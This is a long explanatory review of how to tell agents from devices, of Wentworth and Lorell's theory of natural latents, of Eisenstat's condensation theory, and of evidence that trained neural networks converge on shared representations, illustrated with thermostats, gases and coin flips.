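They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description says which way to move given the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it. An agent description names one of the balloons as the goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, it was almost certainly a device. A triangle that moved at random had a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither kind of description predicted its moves well.

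One path shows how much the modeller's choices matter. The triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching it. The figures give odds of about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent if agents may change their goals, but about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device if agents must keep the same goal throughout.

Orseau and colleagues find that describing the thermostat by a rule is about as simple as describing it by a goal, which puts it "on the knife edge". More observation wouldn't settle which description is better. Suppose the rule and the goal each take 30 bits to write down, and each predicts the heater perfectly. If a description's prior weight halves with every extra bit, the odds start even and stay even, because every new observation is equally likely under both. In a language where the rule takes 35 bits and the goal still takes 30, the odds are 32 to 1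 that the thermostat is an agent, and more observation doesn't change them either.

In other cases one description predicts better, and evidence soon outweighs modest differences in prior probability. The program AlphaGo contains a network that chooses moves in the board game Go. Describing the network as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short. Comparing lengths also answers part of the challenge from McGregor and colleagues. A goal that copies out a system's whole behaviour always exists, but it is at least as long as a description of the behaviour itself, so the comparison doesn't favour it.

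### Whose computing power, and for what?

The observer's computing power enters the calculation through the planner, a program that works out the best action for a given goal. A device description may include a planner, so anyone can redescribe an agent as a device by adding one, which adds, say, c bits to the description. With equal priors, the odds in favour of an agent can then never exceed 2ᶜ, however much evidence there is. For an observer with unlimited time, like Dennett's Martian, an agent is therefore a device that contains a planner.

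Orseau and colleagues suggest using a prior that also penalises long computations, but this creates the opposite problem. The prior penalises planning in device descriptions but not in agent descriptions, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of the goal twice. For a goal of 20 bits, this lowers the odds of agency by a factor of about a million. The correction may be reasonable, but nothing about the thermostat or the triangle determines its size.

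Which description is more useful also depends on the purpose. If someone wraps a warm hand around the thermostat's sensor in a cold room, the switching rule correctly predicts that the heater will go off, while the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C predicts that it will stay on. If the landlord installs a thermostat that works on a different principle, the old rule is useless, but the goal still predicts the temperature. A repairer should therefore prefer the rule, and a tenant the goal. Both are right for their purposes, so one could state usefulness as a relation between a system, a computing budget and a set of questions. Everyone could then agree on which description is more useful for a given budget and set of questions, much as observers on the train and the platform agree about velocity once they specify a frame. The relation would not, however, single out one budget or set of questions.

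Some researchers check whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with having certain beliefs and acting optimally on them, instead of comparing predictions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) does this for POMDPs, which are decision problems in which part of the world is hidden. Consistency doesn't depend on how fast the observer can calculate, but the test is easy to pass. McGregor and colleagues show that a system that is optimal for some goal and surroundings now will also be optimal later for a suitably updated version of them. Requiring a system's beliefs to stay consistent over time therefore excludes nothing if the system's own resources are unlimited.

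They acknowledge that their framework gives no way to tell which interpretations are better, and suspect that the answer lies in limits on the agent's resources. Such limits do change the results, as with a driver who has no memory, passes two identical exits and lives at the second. Always leaving at an exit means leaving at the first one, and never leaving means missing both. Leaving at each exit with probability p gets the driver home with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The uniquely optimal behaviour among drivers without memory is therefore random, although random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal when there are no limits. Using limits to choose between interpretations of the thermostat would still require someone to specify which limits apply to it.

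### Frames that the system supplies

The remaining replies are attempts to find the frame inside the system, so that no observer has to choose it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, which rejects frame-dependence in a footnote, sorts systems into three classes. In Class I, one can recover the input from the output, apart from noise. In Class II, a fixed transformation loses information or uses memory. In Class III, the transformation changes with the system's activity. Only Class III systems can be agents.

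Thermostats show how hard it is to classify a system independently of how an observer describes it. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, though bang-bang control is ordinarily another name for on/off control. Each placement makes sense under a different description of the input. One can recover the input from whether the heater is on if the input is "too cold" or "warm enough", but not if it is a temperature in degrees.

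The line between Classes II and III has the same weakness. A thermostat that lowers its setting by a fixed rule whenever residents keep turning it down could belong to either class. It is in Class III if the setting is treated as a parameter of the transformation, since the transformation then changes, but in Class II if the setting is treated as part of the thermostat's memory, since the combined rule for output and memory never changes. One could reserve the word "parameter" for quantities that change slowly, but would then have to specify how slowly.

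*A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) addresses the commitment about goals. It describes a living system as one that continually rebuilds the parts that keep it going, and its goal-directedness as a bias towards staying viable. This is a reason to discount the thermostat's 20 °C, since the device lasts equally well at 18 °C. However, the account is explicit about its time scales, and it also needs a boundary around the system, because a household replaces a thermostat's worn-out switch but the thermostat alone doesn't.

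Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, offer the most direct answer to the problem of choosing variables by separating the coarse-graining that an observer applies from the one that the system performs itself. In a cell's signalling network, for example, the rules of interaction determine which molecular differences affect what happens next, whether or not a biologist is watching. Similarly, the thermostat's switch responds to the difference between 19 and 21 °C but not to the difference between 21 and 30 °C. This is a fact about the thermostat, but if the boundary includes the air, the difference between 21 and 30 °C also matters, because a room at 30 °C takes longer to cool.

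Horibe and Suzuki require an agent to generate its own goals, so having its own coarse-graining isn't enough to make a system an agent. They classify machines with assigned objectives separately. One of their examples of anticipation is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its respiration genes when its surroundings get warmer, before oxygen runs out. If warmth stops predicting a lack of oxygen, bacteria can evolve a weaker response. But the lineage, rather than the individual bacterium, makes that change over generations, much as a manufacturer redesigns a thermostat that no longer suits its customers. It is easiest to count the bacterium's goal as its own and the thermostat's as assigned if the system's boundary includes the bacterium's ancestors but leaves out the thermostat's designers.

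## A gas at equilibrium and the theory of natural latents

Some variables look privileged because many separate parts of the world carry information about them. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and people who study it by very different methods end up using its temperature. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which two observers' variables must correspond, even if the observers built their models separately. Such variables might provide the descriptions that the invariance criterion needs.

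The theory of natural latents addresses a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Two models can make identical predictions while using completely different internal variables. A *latent variable*, or latent, is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain how observed quantities are related, and the same observations usually fit many sets of latents.

### Mediation and redundancy

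Take a sealed container of gas at equilibrium and choose two small chunks of it that are far apart. Let X₁ and X₂ be their complete states, meaning the position and velocity of every molecule. Someone who doesn't know the temperature can learn about X₂ from X₁, because fast molecules in one chunk make fast molecules in the other more likely. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more, since countless collisions have wiped out any detailed connection between the chunks. The temperature therefore *mediates* between them. In general, a latent Λ is a mediator if

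P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

for every value λ that it can take.

The temperature is also *redundant*, which means that each chunk reveals it without the other. A cubic millimetre of air has about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their speeds are enough to estimate the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. A latent Λ′ is exactly redundant if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

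Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. Either condition alone is easy to meet. X₁ is a mediator, because once we know X₁, we can't learn anything more about X₂ from it. But X₁ isn't redundant, because X₂ doesn't reveal it. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 °C is redundant, because either chunk reveals it unless the temperature is extremely close to 20 °C. But it isn't a mediator, because if we know only that the gas is warmer than 20 °C, we can still learn from one chunk how much warmer the other is.

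### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. An informal proof takes four steps:

1. Fix a value of Λ. Because Λ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. Because Λ′ is redundant, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal.
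3. Suppose that each of them has the value v with probability p. Independence implies that both have it with probability p². But whenever one has the value v, so does the other, so this probability is also p.
4. Therefore p = p², and p is 0 or 1. For each value of Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible.

Two people who toss separate coins can be certain of getting the same result every time only if the results are fixed in advance, for example because both coins have two heads.

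The theorem also has an approximate version. Let H(Λ′ | X₁) be the entropy of Λ′, or the uncertainty about it in bits, that remains on average after someone sees X₁. Let ε be the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives the theorem in a few lines from standard inequalities. If all three errors on the right-hand side are small, the mediator nearly determines the redundant variable.

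In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (whether heads or tails was in the majority), and then flips it another 1,000 times. Beforehand, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is only approximately redundant, because if the coin is nearly fair, the second batch may have a different majority. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

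A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so there is real doubt only if the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The doubt in that band is about 1 bit, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's form of the theorem allows the same redundancy error for each batch. It therefore implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so the inequality above halves this limit to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. But the majority isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't include that information.

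### One variable in two models

Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same parts. Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, so Λ determines Λ′. Λ′ also determines Λ, by the same argument with the roles exchanged. Each value of one therefore corresponds to exactly one value of the other, and the two latents differ only in how their values are labeled, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

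This result makes it possible to translate between models. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each uses a latent that mediates between the chunks. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. For example, if Alice's latent is the temperature, she can calculate it from Bob's latent whether he uses the average energy per molecule or the temperature together with the exact state of one chunk.

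The guarantee doesn't limit how hard the translation can be. Bob's latent could be an encrypted version of the temperature, which determines the temperature but is useless in practice to anyone without the key.

Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each and is therefore redundant. The argument also requires Alice's latent to be a mediator. As a commenter on *Natural latents* pointed out, she could otherwise use a constant, which is trivially a function of anything Bob might choose.

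### How close to exact?

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be worked out with certainty from each part, and the parts are independent once its value is known. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows that a little noise can break this condition. Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ be a copy of it, except that 1 per cent of the time X₂ is a fresh random bit. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each of them, and knowing a constant doesn't make them independent.

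X₁ is nonetheless a good approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and seeing X₂ leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about X₁.

The error is harder to remove for continuous quantities. In an example from *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. The bias mediates exactly between their results. But if Alice also sees Bob's rolls, she has twice as much data, which halves the variance of her estimate and gives her another half a bit of information about the bias, however many times they have already rolled. For two nearly identical measurements with normally distributed errors, no exact mediator can reduce the error below half a bit. An approximate mediator can reduce the larger of the two kinds of error to about a fifth of a bit.

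Errors of this size hardly matter for the gas, because two cubic-millimetre chunks share more than 20 bits of information about its temperature if that temperature could be anything from 5 to 35 °C. The same errors would be serious for parts that share only a bit or two.

Some latents are partly random, such as a noisy reading of the temperature. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a computer-checked proof that if a random latent approximately meets both conditions, some non-random function of the observations does too, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Another contributor has since lowered this factor to 96. So if a random latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, there is a non-random one with a total error below 0.1 bits.

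### Nearly the same predictions

The theory's two most important assumptions for the invariance criterion are that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and that they split the world into the same observed parts.

Near agreement on predictions isn't enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a communication channel that takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. The output equals the input if the channel works and is random if it is broken. Alice is almost sure that the channel works, and assigns a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰ to it being broken. Bob is just as sure that it is broken.

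Alice's natural latent is the whole message. Bob expects the input and output to be unrelated, so his is a constant. Their latents differ by a million bits, but the relative entropy between their predictions is only about 50 bits, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to bring either of them to the other's view.

Calling this near agreement is a stretch, because each would offer odds of about a quadrillion to one against the other's view. Two engineers who had both measured the heated room wouldn't differ this much. But the example shows that a small relative entropy doesn't guarantee similar latents in general. One way of constructing latents, which redraws each part at random given all the others, comes with a guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows.

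### Three bits split in different ways

The assumption about the split is harder to drop. Let L, A and B be independent fair bits. Each row of the table divides the same three bits of information between two observed parts, and anyone who sees both parts can recover all three.

| First part | Second part | Natural latent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, A | L, B | L | 1 bit |
| L, A | B | Constant | 0 bits |
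| L, A | A, B | A | 1 bit |
| L, A, B | L, A, B | All three | 3 bits |

In the first row, each part determines L, and once we know L, the remaining bits A and B are independent. In the second row, the parts are already independent, so the natural latent is a constant. All four rows satisfy the theory exactly, so we can't use the theory to tell which of them is right.

The first row records L twice. Duplication of this sort is common in the world, as the gas shows, which is a reply to the objection that it gives the row an unfair advantage. A simple re-encoding can also remove it. Suppose the second part contains its own physical copy of L, and we replace that copy with a record of whether it matches the copy in the first part. No information is lost, because anyone who sees both parts can reconstruct the original copy. But the new record always reads "match", so the second part now contains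 only B and a constant, which turns the first row into the second.

Relabelling within each part has no such effect. Suppose someone replaces (L, A) with (M, A), where M records whether L and A are equal. The first part still reveals L, since A and M together determine it. More generally, let g₁ and g₂ be any reversible relabellings of the two parts:

(x₁, x₂) → (g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂)).

An observer can undo g₁ and then apply f₁ as before, so the natural latent is still redundant. The parts also remain independent given the latent, because renaming the outcomes doesn't change their probabilities.

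The theory's invariance class therefore includes every reversible relabelling that acts on each part separately, however strange, and excludes those that mix the parts. Neither the class nor the proof involves goals or optimizers.

### What natural latents can select

This is progress on the heated room, because two observers who describe distant chunks of air in different units, or even in different codes, will find the same natural latent. A description that records only whether the number of molecules moving left is odd or even isn't a natural latent, because you can't tell from either chunk whether the number for the whole room is odd or even.

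But the natural latent is unique only up to relabelling, so a temperature and its logarithm count as the same latent. The theory therefore can't settle how many bits of optimization a target is worth, since for the ball in the valley that number depended on the choice of labels. The theory also identifies the latent separately at each moment. The same labels have to apply throughout, because an observer who can change them from one minute to the next can make a steady temperature seem to change, as the table of relabelled distances did for the robot.

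A variable that can be determined from only one part is never a natural latent. In the ring of four bits, bit a returned to 0 after someone flipped it. If each bit is a separate part, a can't be determined from the other three, so the theory gives no reason to single out a.

The parts can also be the same system at different times. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems that conserve one component of their state while scrambling the rest, and the natural latent between an early state and a much later one is the conserved component. Suppose an observer doesn't know a room's thermostat setting. The air temperatures on Monday and Thursday both roughly reveal it, and are roughly independent once it is known, so the natural latent is the thermostat's target. But the colour of a brick is also a natural latent between Monday and Thursday. The theory can help identify variables in which to look for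 a target, but another test is needed to determine whether anything steers towards it.

### Locality and centre-of-mass coordinates

In 2023, before Wentworth and Lorell's paper, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work on this subject. They objected that all his definitions depended on how someone divided a system into variables. One of their examples has two particles that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones.

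Suppose that both particles are near +10 cm or both are near −10 cm, with equal probability, and that each is off by an independent, normally distributed error of about 1 cm. Either particle's position almost certainly identifies the side, and the two positions are independent once the side is known, so the natural latent is the side, which is 1 bit. Physicists also commonly describe two particles by their centre of mass and their separation, meaning the distance and direction from one to the other. The centre of mass identifies the side, but the separation depends only on the errors. Because the errors are normally distributed and equal in size, the centre of mass and the separation are independent, so the natural latent under this description is a constant.

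Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world into variables. Things mostly affect what is near them, so it makes little sense to use variables that combine the states of patches of space that are far apart. Each patch can still be described internally in different ways, but this choice doesn't affect the natural latents.

Jenner objected that describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their positions relative to it seems reasonable, although it isn't local. Wentworth's idea of a reasonable description must therefore exclude some descriptions that physicists might want to use. Jenner added that local changes can build up. If someone mixes the first patch with the second, then the second with the third, and so on, every step is local, but the final variables may involve the whole system.

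The build-up is a good objection to allowing every local transformation. It doesn't apply if we fix separate regions first and relabel only within each one, because any sequence of such relabellings keeps the regions separate.

The centre-of-mass example shows that useful descriptions needn't be local, but locality doesn't have to include every useful description. It restricts the parts we start from, and the latents we then find can extend over the whole system, as temperature does. A rigid object's centre of mass can be such a latent, since anyone who knows the shape of a chair and the position and orientation of one leg can work out where the chair's centre of mass is. We can't work out the centre of mass of a loose cloud of particles from any single particle, so the theory gives no reason to select it, however convenient it is for calculation.

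### Is locality circular?

We can define locality by which things directly affect which others, without mentioning targets, but we still need a reason to think it matters for optimizers. One reason is that an optimizing system has to recover from disturbances, and ordinary disturbances, such as an open window, start in a particular place.

A deeper worry is that we may recognise what is local only because we have already divided the world into parts. In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) asked whether a quantum system's *spectrum*, the list of energies it can have, is enough to work out a division into parts that interact only in small groups. A system's *Hamiltonian* determines how it changes over time, and for most Hamiltonians no such division exists. But when one does, they argue, it is almost always the only one.

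Their proof assumes that at least one Hamiltonian of the relevant kind has a unique local division. They found such an example numerically for a small number of parts and expect the result to hold for larger systems. They also mention a similar choice in classical physics. Four particles that move along a line and interact only on contact can be redescribed as two particles moving in a plane, but then the interactions are no longer local. The four-particle description is therefore preferred on grounds of locality, regardless of what anyone wants to do with the particles.

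There are exceptions, called *dualities*, in which the same system has two different local descriptions. A standard example is a row of tiny magnets. We can describe it by the direction of each magnet, or by whether each pair of neighbouring magnets points the same way, plus the direction of the magnet at one end. In both descriptions, the interactions are between neighbours. Suppose that all the magnets point up or all point down, with equal probability. In the original variables, we can read the direction from either of two distant stretches of the row, so the natural latent is 1 bit. In the new variables, the direction appears only at the end and every other entry is "same", so the natural latent is a constant. The three-bit example therefore has a physical counterpart in which locality can't determine which description to use.

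*Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) argues that any method based only on the spectrum would yield infinitely many divisions. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Cotler and colleagues count two divisions as equivalent if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both. For example, we could describe every region by the state it will be in an hour from now. If the laws don't change over time, they look the same in this description, although each new variable may depend on the present states of many regions. This ambiguity is fairly harmless for the criterion, because the heated room still settles near 20 °C, just an hour earlier.

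Approximate locality is a much weaker restriction. Cao, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Wave packets from the spectrum*, started with a random Hamiltonian for 11 two-state quantum systems, all interacting with one another. By choosing new variables, they turned it into a row of sites along which particles travel in compact packets. They show that any Hamiltonian can be made to look like a theory of this kind. So locality would exclude very little if it required only a rough resemblance to local physics. Ordinary space is still a strong candidate because the known laws are local in it to a very good approximation, but the restriction has to require that level of precision.

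Even in ordinary space, someone has to choose which regions to compare. Two chunks of air inside the heated room share the room's temperature. A chunk in the room and a chunk in the street share almost nothing, because the heater keeps the room near 20 °C whatever the weather. All three chunks are local, but the natural latent is the room's temperature for the two indoor chunks and a constant for the indoor and outdoor pair.

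## Whether observers share variables and what that settles

A natural latent has to show up in every part being compared. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, removes this restriction. A model can contain many latents, each with a label that lists the observed variables it helps to explain. In the heated room example, the label for the room's temperature lists the two indoor chunks of air, and the label for the weather lists the chunk outside. Eisenstat proved that two observers who organise their latents well enough in this way end up with corresponding latents. Condensation could therefore supply shared descriptions in more cases than natural latents can.

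### Filing information where it belongs

*Condensation*, Abram Demski's review of the theory, compares it to running an information desk. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks some questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Information that bears on two questions therefore belongs in one notebook with both tags. If it is copied into a separate notebook for each question, a visitor who asks both gets it twice, and if it is in a notebook with every tag, visitors who ask neither question get it too.

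In the mathematical version, the questions are the *given variables* X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latents Λ_S, where S is the set of given variables to which the latent contributes. Each given variable must be a function of the latents that contribute to it. For any set Q of given variables, the *conditioned score* is

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents whose labels contain S and more),

where the sum covers every S that has a member in common with Q. Conditioning on the broader latents is fair because a clerk who fetches Λ_S always fetches those too.

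The score can't be lower than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the variables in Q. The latents that the clerk fetches determine those variables, so the latents together contain at least H(X_Q) bits, and the sum counts each of those bits at least once. A model is a *perfect condensation* if its score equals H(X_Q) for every Q.

This example again uses the three fair bits L, A and B, with X₁ = (L, A) and X₂ = (L, B). The table compares three ways to classify the bits.

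| Contributes to both | Only to X₁ | Only to X₂ | Score for X₁ | Score for X₂ | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | A | B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nothing | L, A | L, B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| L, A, B | Nothing | Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The joint entropies are 2, 2 and 3 bits, so only the first row is perfect.

A model is a perfect condensation exactly when it meets two conditions. First, each given variable must determine, on its own, every latent that contributes to it. Second, given the latents with broader labels than Λ_S, Λ_S must be independent of all other latents except those with narrower labels.

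If two models are perfect condensations of the same given variables, then for every label S, Λ_S and the broader latents in one model together determine the corresponding group in the other. The theorem must compare groups because single latents may differ between the models. For example, one observer might file A under X₁, while another files whether A equals L there. Neither entry determines the other without L, which both observers file under a broader label.

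Natural latents are a special case. With two given variables, the latent that contributes to both in a perfect condensation is a natural latent. Conversely, take a natural latent Λ over any number of variables, let it contribute to all of them, and file each Xᵢ under its own label. Then

score(Q) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) = H(Λ) + H(X_Q | Λ) = H(X_Q).

The second step holds because Λ mediates, and the third because any one of the variables reveals Λ. If Λ meets the two conditions only approximately, the score exceeds its minimum by the sum of the two errors.

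Clusters show what the more general theory adds. Suppose that two buildings have two rooms each, with ten thermometers in every room. It takes 5 bits to specify a building's typical temperature, 4 bits for how a room differs from it and 2 bits for each thermometer's own error, and every reading reveals all three. With these as the latents, answering a question about one thermometer takes 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 bits, and answering one about all 40 takes 10 + 16 + 80 = 106 bits. Both are the lowest possible. Another model might generate each reading from all the earlier ones. It makes the same predictions and also needs 106 bits for the whole set, but it needs 106 bits for the fortieth thermometer alone too, because that reading depends on all the others.

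### Imperfect condensations and the given variables

Real readings give only a rough estimate of a room's temperature, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more. It allows scores above the minimum, in which case some of the information in one observer's latent may have spread into neighbouring latents in the other's model. The more this happens, the wider the group of latents the guarantee covers.

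Even this requirement can be too strict. One toss reveals little about a coin's bias, so single tosses don't condense well, although the bias is clearly what they have in common. In *research directions in condensation varieties of objectivity*, Eisenstat defines an *almost perfect condensation*, in which a large enough group of given variables must reveal a latent, but a single variable need not. His example is a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of two rolls, and each die takes part in many sums, so enough sums reveal every die's bias.

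How closely two such models match depends on how far apart the labels are within each model. If the labels are far enough apart in both models, the latents match one to one. If they are far enough apart in only one, each of that model's latents matches a group of latents in the other. If they are not far enough apart in either, a small set of latents in one model still determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat outlines these results without giving proofs.

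His example of the last case is a random walk in which each step is +1 or −1. Suppose one observer records the position after 512 steps and another records it after 496 and after 528. The records have no variable in common, but the second observer can estimate the first observer's entry to within about 3, compared with about 23 for someone who has neither of the second observer's entries. This would satisfy a covariant criterion, which doesn't require the variables to match one to one.

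Some variables don't condense well. In the earlier example of two fair coins and a variable that records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, so a latent that can be determined from either one of a pair must be a constant. If we file each variable separately, we need 3 bits for all three, although their joint entropy is 2 bits. If we file each coin under both itself and the match, the total falls to 2 bits, but answering a question about the match alone then takes 2 bits instead of 1.

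The theory also needs someone to supply the given variables. Demski explains that Eisenstat avoided calling them "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Demski suggests thinking of them as the questions that interest us. As with natural latents, dividing the same information differently can change which latents observers share. Condensation therefore starts with observers who already agree on the given variables and extends that agreement to the latents behind them. According to Demski, Eisenstat aims to explain what agents have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world.

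### Does everyone need the pressure of a gas?

Martín Soto questioned that initial agreement in a 2024 conversation with Wentworth. Pressure and the position of a single molecule group the possible states of a gas differently. Knowing the pressure gives us practically no information about where the molecule is, so an observer who cares only about that molecule seems to have no use for pressure.

Wentworth replied that observers don't choose which distinctions they can draw. A collision magnifies an error in a molecule's direction roughly a hundredfold, so ten collisions, which take about a billionth of a second in air, magnify it about 10²⁰ times. Without extremely precise measurements, someone predicting where the molecule will be in a minute can do no better than someone who knows only the gas's pressure, temperature and volume.

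Soto concluded that natural variables depend on an observer's senses, and Wentworth agreed. Both expected capable observers to converge anyway, because they can extend their senses, as people did when they built infrared cameras. Wentworth added that some goals become clear only late. In a game that reveals its winning condition near the end, for example, a player has reason to track many variables until then. Soto also considered calling a variable natural if it is a good summary for the average observer. This would require a measure over observers, which is no easier to justify than a measure over positions in a valley.

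Alfred Harwood goes further in *Abstractions are not Natural*, arguing that when two systems share variables, it is nearly always because they have similar senses, environments, limits on memory and computing, and goals. For example, a learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". If observers must be similar in all four ways, the claim that they converge comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

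Harwood imagines a game to isolate the effect of goals. A player moves a cursor over a 6 × 6 grid of black or white pixels and can flip the pixel under it. Player A wants the top half black and the bottom half white, while Player B wants the central 4 × 4 square black and the rim white. If both have to use short programs, A will probably use the variable "top half" and B the variable "centre", although they see the same grid in the same way.

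In reply, Wentworth accepted that the environments have to be similar, and that observers with very different senses must be more capable in order to converge. But he expects sufficiently general systems to converge whatever their goals, and said that a failure to converge would count against his hypothesis. He doesn't rule out using other variables, since a system could simulate everything at a finer level, but that might take exponentially more computing power or data. Another commenter pointed out that if A and B play on the same board, A needs the variable "centre" to predict what B will do.

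The theory of natural latents supports both Harwood and this commenter. Before anyone plays, the pixels are random and independent, so the natural latent is a constant and neither "top half" nor "centre" is special. After a game, an observer who doesn't know which of the two players played can tell from any one of the 18 pixels on which their goals disagree. The player's identity is then a natural latent over those pixels, but only because a player has pursued a goal. Someone who looked for natural variables before the game to decide what would count as a target would have found none.

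Margot Stakenborg's 2026 essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* uses examples from physics. Temperature corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules in an ideal gas but to something else in radiation, so it has no single microscopic counterpart. Physics also uses different theories at different scales, and they often don't fit together smoothly. A learner with data from every scale might therefore end up with a patchwork of representations.

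The point about temperature is only a minor problem for natural latents, because an observer can still infer the same temperature from either of two regions of a hot oven full of radiation. The patchwork is a bigger problem for the invariance criterion, because D must contain suitable descriptions of bacteria, thermostats and markets.

### What trained networks have in common

Neural networks offer a way to test whether observers converge. Wentworth and Lorell think the existing evidence shows that people and AI systems largely converge on the same concepts. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, regardless of their design or whether they learn from pictures or text.

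A common test uses 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that a vision model places closest to it, and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. By chance, the two lists would overlap by about 1 per cent. A larger overlap means the models agree to some extent about which things are alike.

Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which makes a high score by chance more likely. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling the pairs 500 times for each of the 204 combinations of 12 language models and 17 vision models, to see what scores arise by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which also covers 204 combinations, corrects for the size of the networks as well. After this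 correction, it found little evidence that larger models become more alike in their global structure, meaning the pattern of similarities among all the items. Agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, and tests with video gave the same result.

Later work in 2026 is just as mixed. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist no matter how large the models become. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that newer and more capable language models still agree more with vision models than older, weaker ones do, if the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model agree much less with each other than two models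 of the same kind do.

Some of the gap may come from noise. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and two people will caption the same scene differently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) treats the measured agreement in global structure as the true agreement multiplied by a reliability factor for each side. If the true agreement were 0.8 and the factors were 0.7 and 0.5, researchers would measure only 0.28.

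The agreement that remains doesn't have to come from privileged variables, because the networks learn from similar data. *Reality and Practice* accepts that networks converge, but points out that the 2024 analysis identifies the end point as a statistic about which things occur together in the data. Suppose that 10 per cent of photographs show a cat, 10 per cent show a sofa and 5 per cent show both. That is five times the 1 per cent expected if cats and sofas were unrelated. A vision model can learn this from the photographs and a language model from their captions, and each will place cats near sofas in its representations. If people preferred to photograph their cats in the garden, and only 1 per cent of photographs showed both, the two models would still agree, but neither would connect cats with sofas, even if the cats spent just as much time on sofas.

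Stakenborg similarly attributes the convergence to people, who produce nearly all training data, choose what to photograph and write about, and build their instruments to suit human senses. A reader replied with experiments that only partly support this explanation. One network learned which items occur near each other in a sequence. When it could memorise its training text, it reached 97 per cent accuracy, but nothing it had learned carried over to new material. When there was too much text to memorise, its accuracy was only 43 per cent, but its categories also fitted novels it had never seen. Shuffling the items removed 95 per cent of the effect, and the same method worked on gene-expression data. These results suggest that real sequences constrain what a network learns, but a method can work in two fields without finding the same variables in both.

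Even if observers agreed perfectly about what is similar to what, they could still use different variables. For example, two maps of a country can show the same distances between all its towns even though one has north at the top and the other is turned by 45 degrees. How far up the page a town appears is then a different variable on each map. A test that compares only neighbours or distances can't detect this difference.

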